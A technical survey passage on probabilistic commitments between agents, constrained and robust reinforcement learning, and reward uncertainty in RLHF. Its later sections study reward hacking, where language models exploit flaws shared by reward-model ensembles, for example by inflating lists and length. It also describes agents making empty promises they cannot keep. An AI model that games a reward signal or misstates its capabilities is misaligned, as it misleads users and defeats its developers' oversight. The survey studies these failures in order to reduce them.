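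Zhang and colleagues show that the recipient is the one who has difficulty with such promises. Earlier researchers had found them much harder to coordinate with, but assumed that the provider had trouble keeping them. The corresponding cautious assumption is that the gate shuts at the first step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise stays open until the deadline and shuts right after it.

In the same corridor, suppose the gate is open at the start, and the provider has promised only a tiny probability that it will still be open at step 4. The recipient expects the gate to shut at once, so it steps right, to cell 4. It then sees that the gate is still open, which on its assumption means the gate will stay open through step 4. That leaves just enough time to get through, so the recipient turns back. At step 4 it is in cell 1, and the gate shuts in front of it. It heads for the far end and is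 still walking when the run ends after ten steps. It has lost 10, compared with 3 for walking straight to the gate and 6 for ignoring it. The avoidable loss is 7, although the gate is worth only 3.

Opening a gate early can't hurt a recipient that didn't count on it, but shutting one early can hurt a recipient that has already spent time walking toward it. The loss then depends on how much the recipient can waste on the way, and no longer on the gate's value.

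The example is extreme, since nobody would rely much on a promise with a probability close to zero. But the 2023 article also tests other assumptions about timing, and one of them leads to a loss of 14.9 where the gate is worth 12 and the promised probability is 0.3. The article considers five assumptions: (1) the condition holds for as short a time as possible; (2) it holds for as long as possible; (3) the change may come at any step up to the deadline, at an even rate; (4) the change comes at the worst time for the recipient; and (5) it comes at the time that minimizes the recipient's largest regret. For promises to open the gate, the first and fourth are equivalent, and only they keep the loss within the limit. For promises to keep it open, the loss can exceed the limit under any of the five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that no assumption would always keep the loss within the limit, but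 they haven't proved this. They do prove that a provider can cause such losses without ill will, because each of these timings can result from a provider following its own best policy.

They then measured average losses on 2,500 random pairs of providers and recipients. The table gives these losses as a share of what the condition is worth to the recipient, for commitments chosen to maximize joint value. In some versions, the provider also had an action that changed the condition directly and succeeded about 50% or 90% of the time.

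| Promise | Recipient's assumption | No direct action | Direct action, 50% | Direct action, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring about | Holds as briefly as possible | 0.27% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Bring about | Changes at an even rate | 0.06% | 10.66% | 52.79% |
| Preserve | Holds as briefly as possible | 4.00% | 3.08% | 0.71% |
| Preserve | Changes at an even rate | 7.56% | 2.48% | 0.45% |
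| Preserve | Holds as long as possible | 11.04% | 45.09% | 50.00% |

The cautious assumption is safe to use everywhere for promises to bring something about. For promises to preserve something, it loses at most a few percent in this table, which is far from the worst case. But when the provider alone chose the commitment, it lost up to 23%, and no assumption was reliably good.

One remedy is to promise more than one probability. In a second gate experiment from the 2020 paper, the provider walks around a ring of four cells, and entering one of them may flip the gate. Zhang and colleagues let the provider also state the probabilities for the first step and for the step halfway to the deadline. This greatly reduced the recipient's losses from promises to keep the gate open, but made less difference to promises to open it. However, each extra probability constrains the provider further, leaving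 it less freedom to act on what it learns about its uncertain reward.

### Learned and negotiated commitments

Selfish agents may not agree to the commitment with the highest total. In the first table, the recipient gains 2.5 and the robot loses 2 when they move from no promise to a promise of 0.5, so a selfish robot would refuse unless it got something in return.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, train agents to find deals that everyone accepts. At every step, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the resulting joint plan, and decides whether to commit to it. If all of them commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, each agent acts as it likes. Selfish agents therefore don't have to trust each other's promises, but this only works where something can enforce those promises. A committed agent also has no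 choice of action left, whereas the gate robot can still choose any policy that keeps its promise.

Since 2022, Zhang has led *Cooperative Planning and Learning via Scalable and Learnable Multi-Agent Commitments*, a project funded by a US National Science Foundation grant of about $332,000. Its abstract proposes to redesign the planning methods for probabilistic commitments to handle long horizons and complex perception and action. Zhang's *Research Statement* describes two results that take a different form. In the first, a network determines which other agents' actions each agent considers when choosing its own. This is a compromise between choosing all actions jointly, which becomes impractical with many agents, and choosing them independently, which can give poor results. In the second, self-driving cars in a simulator commit to a future trajectory, which helps other cars merge onto a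 highway. A trajectory gives the other cars much more information than a deadline and a probability would, but it leaves the committing car less freedom.

Agents built on language models can state their commitments in words, which makes it harder to tell what they have promised. *GenCoord* (2026) has each agent write down its own steps and the steps it wants from the other agent in a short formal language. If the two plans agree on who hands over what, and no step has to wait for itself, a program merges them into a commitment and later checks it against a record of the agents' actions. For example, a delivery of planks counts toward the other agent's building work only if the quantity and the order of the steps match. The recipient can verify that the provider did its part, which is hard with a single probabilistic promise. But the agents may have agreed on the wrong division of work, so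 *GenCoord* scores keeping the commitment separately from completing the task.

Language-model agents also promise things they have no means of doing, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from an agent that won't be running tomorrow and can't schedule anything. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls a promise empty if no possible execution would fulfill it at the promised time. Such a promise corresponds to a commitment that no policy can satisfy. This test is weaker than the one for a probabilistic commitment. An agent whose reminder tool works one time in ten would pass it, but a user deciding whether to set an alarm as well would still need to know that figure.

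## Unknown dynamics and large problems

The linear programs need a variable for every action in every state, as well as exact transition probabilities. A robot that relies on a camera has far more possible states than any program can list, and the probability that a robot's moves will fail in a new building isn't known in advance. In such cases, designers usually choose a policy with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and improve the parameters through trial runs, often in a simulator.

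The improvement follows the slope of the policy's value, which the agent can estimate from its runs:

∇V = E[ Σₜ rₜ Σ_{h ≤ t} ∇ log π(a_h | s_h) ].

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters. A step along this slope makes actions more likely if high rewards tended to follow them. The transition probabilities do not appear in the formula, so a record of states, actions and rewards is enough to estimate the slope.

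Most of these methods constrain the expected value of a quantity summed over the run. A commitment fits this form if the agent counts 1 for being in a target state at the deadline and 0 otherwise, because the expected sum is then the probability of success. Many methods also discount, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With a deadline at step T, the promised probability ρ then becomes a minimum of γᵀρ on the expected discounted sum. If γ = 0.99 and T = 100, an error of 0.01 in that sum is an error of about 0.027 in the probability.

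### Putting a price on the promise

A bonus for opening the gate has already served to compute committed benchmarks. The *Lagrangian method* finds the right bonus by trial and error. It combines the value and the promise in one expression,

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ [Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | π) − ρ],

where the *multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the price of the promise. The agent then repeats two steps:

1. Change the policy to increase L, which means earning the ordinary reward plus λ for reaching the target.
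2. Change the price to λ + η [ρ − Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | π)], or to zero if this is negative. The number η sets the size of the step.

The weight on the commitment rises while the agent falls short of its promise and drops when the agent exceeds it. The method is called *primal-dual* because it updates both the policy (the primal variable) and this weight (the dual variable).

Suppose the gate robot plans for the mean reward without inspecting, starts with a price of 0 and uses η = 1. It always chooses the best job at the current price, choosing X if there is a tie. X is worth 5 and the gate is worth 2 + λ, so the robot goes to X for seven rounds while the price rises from 0 to 3.5. At 3.5 it goes to the gate, the price drops to 3, and it goes back to X. From then on it alternates between the two.

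Averaging over the rounds gives the right policy, although no single round does. Each round raises the price by at least η times the shortfall, so after n rounds the average shortfall is at most the current price divided by ηn. After 1,000 rounds, that is at most 0.0035. The robot can pick one of the 1,000 rounds at random and follow its policy, which means choosing between the gate and X with nearly equal probability. The promise holds only for this mixture. The gate never opened during the first seven rounds, so the robot should do its trial runs in a simulator.

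### Why the price is enough when the model is known

The original problem is to find max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ). If a policy breaks the commitment, a large enough λ makes L arbitrarily low, so the maximum is at a policy that keeps it. The *dual problem* is to find min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ). Its value is never lower than that of the original problem, and the difference is the *duality gap*.

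For a known model and randomized policies, the gap is zero. This follows from the shape of the provider's best value v(p) as the promised probability p rises, since the graph of v never bends upward. Some line through the point at ρ, with slope −λ, therefore lies on or above the whole graph. A policy that reaches the target with probability p earns at most v(p), so

V(π) + λ(p − ρ) ≤ v(p) + λ(p − ρ) ≤ v(ρ).

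At this multiplier, no policy makes L larger than v(ρ), the best value of a policy that keeps the commitment. For the gate robot, the multiplier is 3, and the original and dual problems both have value 3.5. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the dual value is still 3.5, but the robot's best option is to go to the gate every time and earn 2, so the gap is 1.5.

The same argument shows that an uncertain reward doesn't create a gap. A policy's worst value over the reward hypotheses is the minimum of several linear functions of its occupancy measure, so the best guaranteed value is also concave.

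Liu and colleagues make use of this in their game between a policy and an adversary. For a maximin provider, the adversary would choose a weight w_k for each reward hypothesis as well as the price, and the two would play for

Σₖ w_k V_k(π) + λ [Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | π) − ρ].

In the gate example, the adversary can choose a weight of 0.35 for R1 and a multiplier of 2. The gate and Z are then both worth 4, X is worth 3.5 and Y is worth 3.9, so no policy raises the expression above 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, the guaranteed value found earlier. For minimax regret, V_k − V*_k replaces V_k, and the planner has to estimate the benchmarks V*_k first.

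In each round, their algorithm takes several steps for the adversary, then one for the policy. After K rounds, its distance from a *stationary point* is of order 1/√K. At such a point, no small change to the policy helps, but a very different policy might still be better. The proof also requires the objective to be strongly curved in the adversary's choice. The expression above is linear in the weights and the price, so the theorem covers it only if the planner adds a small curved penalty. Liu and colleagues' setting has uncertain objectives, fixed dynamics and constraints on expected costs. The guarantee applies to the final policy, not to the runs that produce it.

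### When the worst model depends on the question

If the transition probabilities are uncertain, a cautious agent may want to keep its commitment and earn a good reward under every possible model. The worst model for the commitment may not be the worst for the reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this mismatch can create a duality gap.

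In their example, an agent earns 1 for each step it spends at home, and it must also spend some time away. Whenever it is at home, it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with some probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always returns after one step away. Each later step counts half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5). If the agent tries to leave with probability q, its worst-case totals are

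time at home: 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875q), if attempts succeed 75% of the time,

time away: 0.125q / (0.5 + 0.0625q), if they succeed 25% of the time.

Ma and colleagues set the required time away to 1, which no policy can reach, since the maximum is 2/9. But their formulas also give a duality gap when the requirement is 0.1, which is within reach. The agent then needs q ≈ 0.42 and earns 1.727, while the dual problem has value 1.755.

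The agent could earn 1.755 by choosing at random, once at the start, whether to try to leave at every opportunity (with probability 0.45) or never to try. Its time away is then 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 in the worst case. Under a single known model, a policy that looks only at the current state could copy this mixture exactly. With two possible models, no single q is enough, because the policy would need q ≈ 0.37 to match the mixture's reward under one model and q ≈ 0.42 to match its time away under the other.

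The gap therefore comes from the agent's lack of memory, as in the ten-location example where a longer lookahead did worse. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhengfei Zhang and others that the gap disappears if the agent may choose at random among deterministic policies at the start of each run. They set this result aside because it changes the class of policies. A provider that can record the random choice has no reason to set the result aside, although it would have to store all the policies in the mixture. Ma and colleagues also point out that a gap means a primal-dual method lacks its usual guarantee, but doesn't prove that the method will fail.

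The policy step is harder too. For a fixed weight on the bonus, standard robust planning looks for one model that is worst for the reward and the bonus together. The true problem has a separate worst model for each, so using a single model makes the value estimate too optimistic.

Unknown dynamics also make exact programs harder to solve. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, notes that earlier researchers could use linear or convex programs when only the costs were uncertain. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the exact worst-case problem has constraints that multiply pairs of unknowns. Even to get this formulation, Varagapriya had to restrict the agent to policies that depend only on the current state, which can make the result worse.

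### Which models count as possible

Most methods for finding the worst model for a policy assume that the transition probabilities for each action in each state can vary independently of all the others. This property, called *rectangularity*, lets a planner find the worst case one action at a time. The search is NP-hard for general sets of models that lack this property.

The assumption can rule out promises that an agent could keep. The robot with a single try at two switches, only one of which works, could promise success with probability 0.5 by picking a switch at random. But if each switch may fail independently, the possible models include one in which neither switch works, and the robot can promise nothing. With a short list of models, a planner can instead evaluate a policy under each one and take the worst result.

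### Methods that need no price

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the algorithm from Ma and colleagues' paper, never computes a price. It remembers the best policy found so far and treats that policy's reward as a further constraint. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case total for each constraint, and then acts on the result:

1. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, take a step that improves that constraint.
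2. If it meets the constraints but earns less than the best reward so far, by more than δ, take a step that improves the reward.
3. Otherwise, save the policy and make its reward the new target.

(As printed, the third case leaves the policy unchanged, so the next round would find the same policy again. A working version also has to take a step toward more reward there, as an earlier algorithm called CRPO does whenever the constraints hold.)

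A step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ / (1 − γ)), where Q is the worst-case total after taking that action, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions each have probability 0.5 and the exponent is 0.1 higher for one, that action's probability rises to about 0.525.

After T rounds, the saved policy's reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best, and it violates each constraint by at most an amount of the same order. Here c measures how far apart two possible models can be. More rounds don't reduce the O(c) term, so the guarantee is useful only when the models are nearly alike. The paper's first version left out c, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after a public discussion with other researchers. The guarantee also requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability, even under its worst model.

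The tests compare RRPO with CRPO, which plans for a single model. In a four-by-six grid, both trained without slipping, and the limit on the expected cost of hitting obstacles or walls was 0.2. CRPO learned the shortest route, which is risky if the floor is slippery, while RRPO learned a longer and safer one. In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06. With gravity raised from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO broke the speed limit much less than CRPO. In a third, a simulated running robot had an energy limit. RRPO ran better within the limit than a robust primal-dual method, and a method that ignored the limit ran best.

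Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, combine the objective and the constraints in a single score. Let J₀ be a policy's worst-case cost, and let D be the largest amount by which it exceeds any limit in the worst case, which is negative if it stays within all of them. Their algorithm, RNPG, minimizes

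max{ J₀ / M, D },

where M is a large number. If the policy breaks a limit by much, D is the larger term, so the algorithm works on the violation. Otherwise it works on the cost.

Suppose costs lie between 0 and H, and M = 2H/ε. A policy that exceeds a limit by ε scores at least ε, but the best permitted policy scores at most H/M = ε/2. The policy with the lowest score therefore violates the limits by less than ε, and its cost is no higher than the best permitted policy's.

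It may still break a promise slightly. For the gate robot, let the cost be how far its average reward falls short of 5. If the robot goes to the gate with probability g and to X otherwise, the cost is 3g and it falls short of its promise by 0.5 − g. With M = 50, the larger of 3g/50 and 0.5 − g is smallest at g ≈ 0.47. The robot can correct for this by planning for 0.53 instead of 0.5, which raises g to exactly 0.5.

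Ganguly and colleagues build in such a margin, called ξ. They prove that a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε² is enough to find a policy that violates no limit and is within ε of the best cost. But they assume that the best permitted policy stays inside every limit by at least ξ. This is false for the gate robot, whose best policy opens the gate exactly as often as it promised, and for any provider whose promise reduces its reward. Without the assumption, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many iterations instead of four times as many, and the policy may violate a limit by up to ε.

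The proof also assumes that a single policy has the lowest score from every starting state. This is doubtful under a commitment, because the best action in a state can then depend on where the provider started.

In the experiments, RNPG used M = 50 and no margin. The comparison was with EPIRC-PGS, a 2024 method by Kitamura and others that guesses an achievable cost, looks for a policy that meets it, and narrows down the guess by binary search. The table gives run times with a discount factor of 0.99:

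| Test problem | RNPG | EPIRC-PGS | Which policies stayed within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimming between six islands | 49 s | 229 s | RNPG only |
| Random MDP, 15 states and 20 actions | 78 s | 316 s | both |
| Frozen lake with random hazards | 160 s | 561 s | both |
| Collecting garbage in a city | 177 s | 400 s | RNPG only |

RNPG also earned more in the two problems where both methods stayed within the limit. On the islands, EPIRC-PGS earned more, but only by exceeding the limit of 42 on the total cost. RNPG did better there than its theoretical guarantee, which for M = 50 and this discount factor is that it exceeds the limit by at most 4.

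Both RRPO and RNPG assume known rewards and uncertain dynamics. They constrain expected discounted totals, and their guarantees apply to the policy they return, not to the policies they try while searching for it.

### Violations during learning

When an agent learns on the job, the runs it makes while learning also count. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies an agent that knows its rewards but not its dynamics, and faces an adversary whose actions also affect what happens next. One example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may react by blocking it. The constraint is a minimum expected total over each run, or *episode*, so it can express a commitment.

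The algorithm, RHC-UCRL, fits a model to the data so far and keeps an error range around each prediction. Before each episode, it chooses the agent's policy assuming the most favorable dynamics within that range. The agent therefore tries actions that might be good, and either gets more reward or learns that the model was wrong. The algorithm chooses the adversary's policy assuming the least favorable dynamics within the range. Both choices use the reward minus a large penalty for any shortfall in the constraint.

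The results bound two sums over T episodes. The first is regret in the reinforcement learning sense, which is the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy. The second is the total shortfall in the constraint, where doing more than required in one episode doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. For example, if an agent has promised a probability of 0.5 and alternates between policies that achieve 0.4 and 0.6, its average is 0.5, but the second sum still grows by 0.1 every other episode.

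Both sums grow more slowly than T, so the average loss and the average violation per episode approach zero. If the violations grew like √T, for example, they might add up to 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000. The average would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 while the total kept rising. The regret bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If each step doubled it, the factor would be about 1,000 for 10 steps and about a million for 20.

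This is a weaker guarantee than a commitment, because the recipients in the early episodes may not get the probability they were promised. The paper also measures violations against the adversary that the algorithm chose for each episode, which may not be the one that would cause the largest violation. In the experiments, the agent almost always met its constraint, unlike an earlier version of the algorithm that had no constraint.

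A provider that is unsure only about its reward can avoid these violations by restricting itself to commitment-satisfying policies from the first episode.

### Robust policies of a required form

Sometimes the designer needs a policy that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Grand-Clément notes that a doctor may find it hard to explain a treatment chosen by a random number generator, and that policies based on the whole history are difficult to store. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) search for a policy of a required form that achieves at least a given value in each of a finite set of known environments.

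In their example, a beetle starts in one of three cells on a small grid and has to reach a target in one corner. A fountain in the middle sprays the beetle in a random direction. The beetle must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same color, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. The possible environments differ in the starting cell, and a single policy has to work for all of them.

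The method combines two programs. A logic solver fixes the policy's choices one at a time, for example north on yellow tiles, then south on red ones. After each choice, a second program computes the highest value the policy could still achieve, however the remaining choices are made. If this is below the required minimum, the solver discards every policy that includes the choices made so far. If it rules out every option, it has proved that no policy of the required form meets the minimum. It can therefore find the smallest decision tree that works in every environment. On a few hundred test problems, the method was at least competitive with specialized methods and orders of magnitude faster than putting the whole problem into one large program.

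The value can be an expected total reward or a probability of reaching a target. The dynamics, the rewards or both may differ between environments, as long as the designer can list the environments. All the computation happens before the agent acts, so there is no learning phase in which it could break a promise. Because the environments are listed, the method doesn't need rectangularity either, and the list would not include a model in which both switches fail.

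But its policies are deterministic, so the designer would have to add a recorded coin toss to the state to handle a promise that requires randomizing, as with the two switches.

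## Uncertain reward models and constraints in training AI systems

The gate robot started with a ready-made list of reward hypotheses, which developers of AI systems rarely have. They may have one reward function that a designer wrote with certain situations in mind, or a collection of judgments about which of two answers is better. They have to work out from this what the true reward might be.

### A written reward as evidence

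*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. If the robot later comes across lava and maximizes her function as written, it may drive straight through it.

They propose that the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. She would have written the same function whether or not she minded lava, because lava made no difference on the maps she was thinking of. The robot should therefore treat both as possible.

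Let φ(ξ) be a list of numbers that describes a route ξ, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. The reward for the route is w·φ(ξ), where w gives a weight to each number. Alice writes the weights w̃. On her training map, these lead to behavior with average features φ̃. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behavior there:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

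where w stands for the true weights and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

The sum runs over all the reward functions she could have written, and φᵢ describes the behavior that the i-th one leads to.

Suppose Alice can write only two reward functions, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. Under hypothesis A, the dirt route is worth 3 and the grass route 1, and under hypothesis B these values are reversed. If β = 1, she writes the dirt function with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. If the robot starts with even odds and she writes the dirt function, it then assigns A a probability of 0.88. If each hypothesis also comes in two versions, with and without a penalty for lava, the odds between the versions don't change, because neither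 training route crosses lava.

Calculating Z is the hard part, because every term requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z from a sample of reward functions or pretend that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behavior her reward function produces.

The robot must then plan with the resulting probabilities. If a lava cell is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, a robot that plans for the mean reward counts it as 0 and takes any shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward weights and plan for the worst of them, as a maximin agent does. They found it more reliable to pick the worst weights separately at each step than once for the whole route. A small sample may contain some weights that make one unfamiliar terrain bad and others that make a second terrain bad, but none that make both bad.

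Like any maximin method, this one also needs a common zero for the rewards. If the designer happens to describe one action by a list of zeros, that action is worth 0 under every hypothesis, and the robot takes it unless the alternative is better under every hypothesis. The best results came from setting the value of the average behavior on the training map to zero.

In the experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In a harder version, the robot could not identify the terrain and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. The robot that used inference and worst-case planning entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the other did worse because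 the true reward was harder to infer from terrain that was already classified.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. They suggest that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if none of the weights on the list are close to the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments and then combines them. It assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice in one environment is independent of her choices in the others, which isn't the case if she forgets lava every time.

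### Reward models for language models

For language models, developers usually learn the reward from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt x and pick the better one. The developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each response y a score r(x, y), so that the scores predict these choices:

Pr(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Finally, they train the language model π to maximize

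E[r(x, y)] − α KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the original model π₀, and α sets the penalty for moving. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training a language model with RLHF can be described as an MDP with an uncertain reward. The state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the transitions are deterministic, so the reward is the uncertain part.

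Training tends to find responses that the reward model scores too highly, a problem researchers call *reward hacking* or *overoptimization*. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the resulting loss, which depends exponentially on the error divided by α. The best policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / α). If a response scores 1 point too high, its probability relative to that of a correctly scored response is too high by a factor of e^(1/α). This factor is about 2.7 when α = 1 and about 148 when α = 0.2.

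### Several reward models as hypotheses

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Each model in this *ensemble* is then a reward hypothesis. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_K for a response:

average: (1/K) Σₖ Rₖ(x, y),

minimum: minₖ Rₖ(x, y),

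variance penalty: average − c × variance of the scores.

For example, suppose five reward models score two responses, and c = 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Average | Minimum | With variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training on the average favors A, and training on either of the others favors B.

The minimum rule is more pessimistic than maximin because it can use a different reward model for each response. If the gate robot had made no promise and tossed a coin between X and Y, its expected reward would be 5 under R1 and 3 under R2, so maximin would value this policy at 3. The minimum rule would value it at 0, because the lowest reward for each job is 0.

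Taking the minimum across reward models also requires their scores to have the same zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores for a prompt, so those scores may all be shifted by a constant that differs from model to model. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

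Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

−α log [(1/K) Σₖ exp(−Rₖ(x, y) / α)].

The soft minimum describes an adversary who can shift weight toward the reward models with low scores but incurs a penalty for doing so. As the penalty's weight α falls from 100 to 1 to 0.1, the value of response A falls from 4.98 to 2.58 to 1.16, moving from the average score toward the minimum. The variance penalty with c = 1/(2α) approximates this value and is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.1, it would give response A a value of −15, far below the lowest of the five scores. The result is purely theoretical, and a variance estimated from only five models has a typical error of about 71%.

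### Early results

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "true" reward to label the comparisons. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the labeled comparisons and used them with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters.

*Best-of-n* generates n responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. When Coste and colleagues used it with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final true score by about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the average did when the labels were noisy. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, preventing overoptimization with an ensemble also required a small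 KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, it required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments and got less encouraging results. They trained reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, some of which shared their *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, while others differed from that stage on. For best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model:

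| Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When a separate language model judged the results of reinforcement learning, its judgments revealed more reward hacking.

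### Errors that all the reward models share

Even with separate pretraining, every model in an ensemble can make the same mistake. In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the data for a helpful assistant, but roughly 50% of responses after training with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance could prevent them.

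Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can achieve. If each of K reward models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K].

Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the variance to a quarter. The panels of four that Afrin and Shihab tested reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

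If the models have no other systematic differences, the expected variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. The more the models share their errors, the more they agree, so disagreement doesn't reveal shared errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can never identify a shared error. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, can distinguish these cases. This may explain a result they cite from Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement trained a reward model no better than choosing them at random.

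Outside evidence can also be hard to get. Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families, each of which could serve as a proxy for true quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training. They compare the best policy for the average score of K reward models with the best policy for the biased score the models share. The difference between the rewards these policies earn shrinks like 1/√K as K grows. If the models share no bias, the second policy is the best policy for the true reward.

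### Recent tests

Afrin and Shihab also measured how often an ensemble of reward models picks a correct answer. A language model with 360 million parameters generated 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics, and five reward models chose among them. Only about 3% of the generated answers were correct.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
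| Average of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Variance penalty | 10.8% |
| Always a correct answer if there is one | 36.7% |

The differences between the average and the other rules were too small to be statistically reliable. The average of five reward models gained 2.8 percentage points over a typical single model and overstated the quality of the chosen answer less, but it still missed most of the correct answers available. Afrin and Shihab say their results may not extend to larger generators or other tasks.

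Computation is another obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that running several large reward models throughout training requires too much of it. The paper instead trains one model to predict several quantiles of the reward and measures uncertainty by the width of the interval between them. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because the reward models share most of their network and differ only in small added parts. However, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with so much in common will also share more errors.

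Choosing responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward also led to better true scores in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which used a 1-billion-parameter language model and a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Two of the comparison methods matched a standard reward model in best-of-n selection but quickly got worse during reinforcement learning. A reward model that works for choosing among finished responses may therefore still be unsafe to train on. This limits what developers can conclude from *RewardUQ* (2026), a common benchmark for uncertainty estimates that deliberately leaves out language model training.

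Other methods try to lower the score of unfamiliar responses directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with a response's estimated unfamiliarity, then picks the highest-scoring of n responses. This could catch a shared error that disagreement misses, provided the response looks unfamiliar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. With this reward model, the language model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas an ordinary reward model was vulnerable to hacking without the penalty.

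Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's responses, retrain the reward model and start again. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar responses when training reward models. This method, too, finds only the errors that the models in the ensemble do not share.

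### A limit on harm

Training can also include a constraint, much as a commitment constrains the gate robot. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one model R to score helpfulness and another, C, to score harm. A response with C above zero counts as harmful. They would like to solve

maximize E[R(x, y)], subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response,

but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every response. They therefore limit the average:

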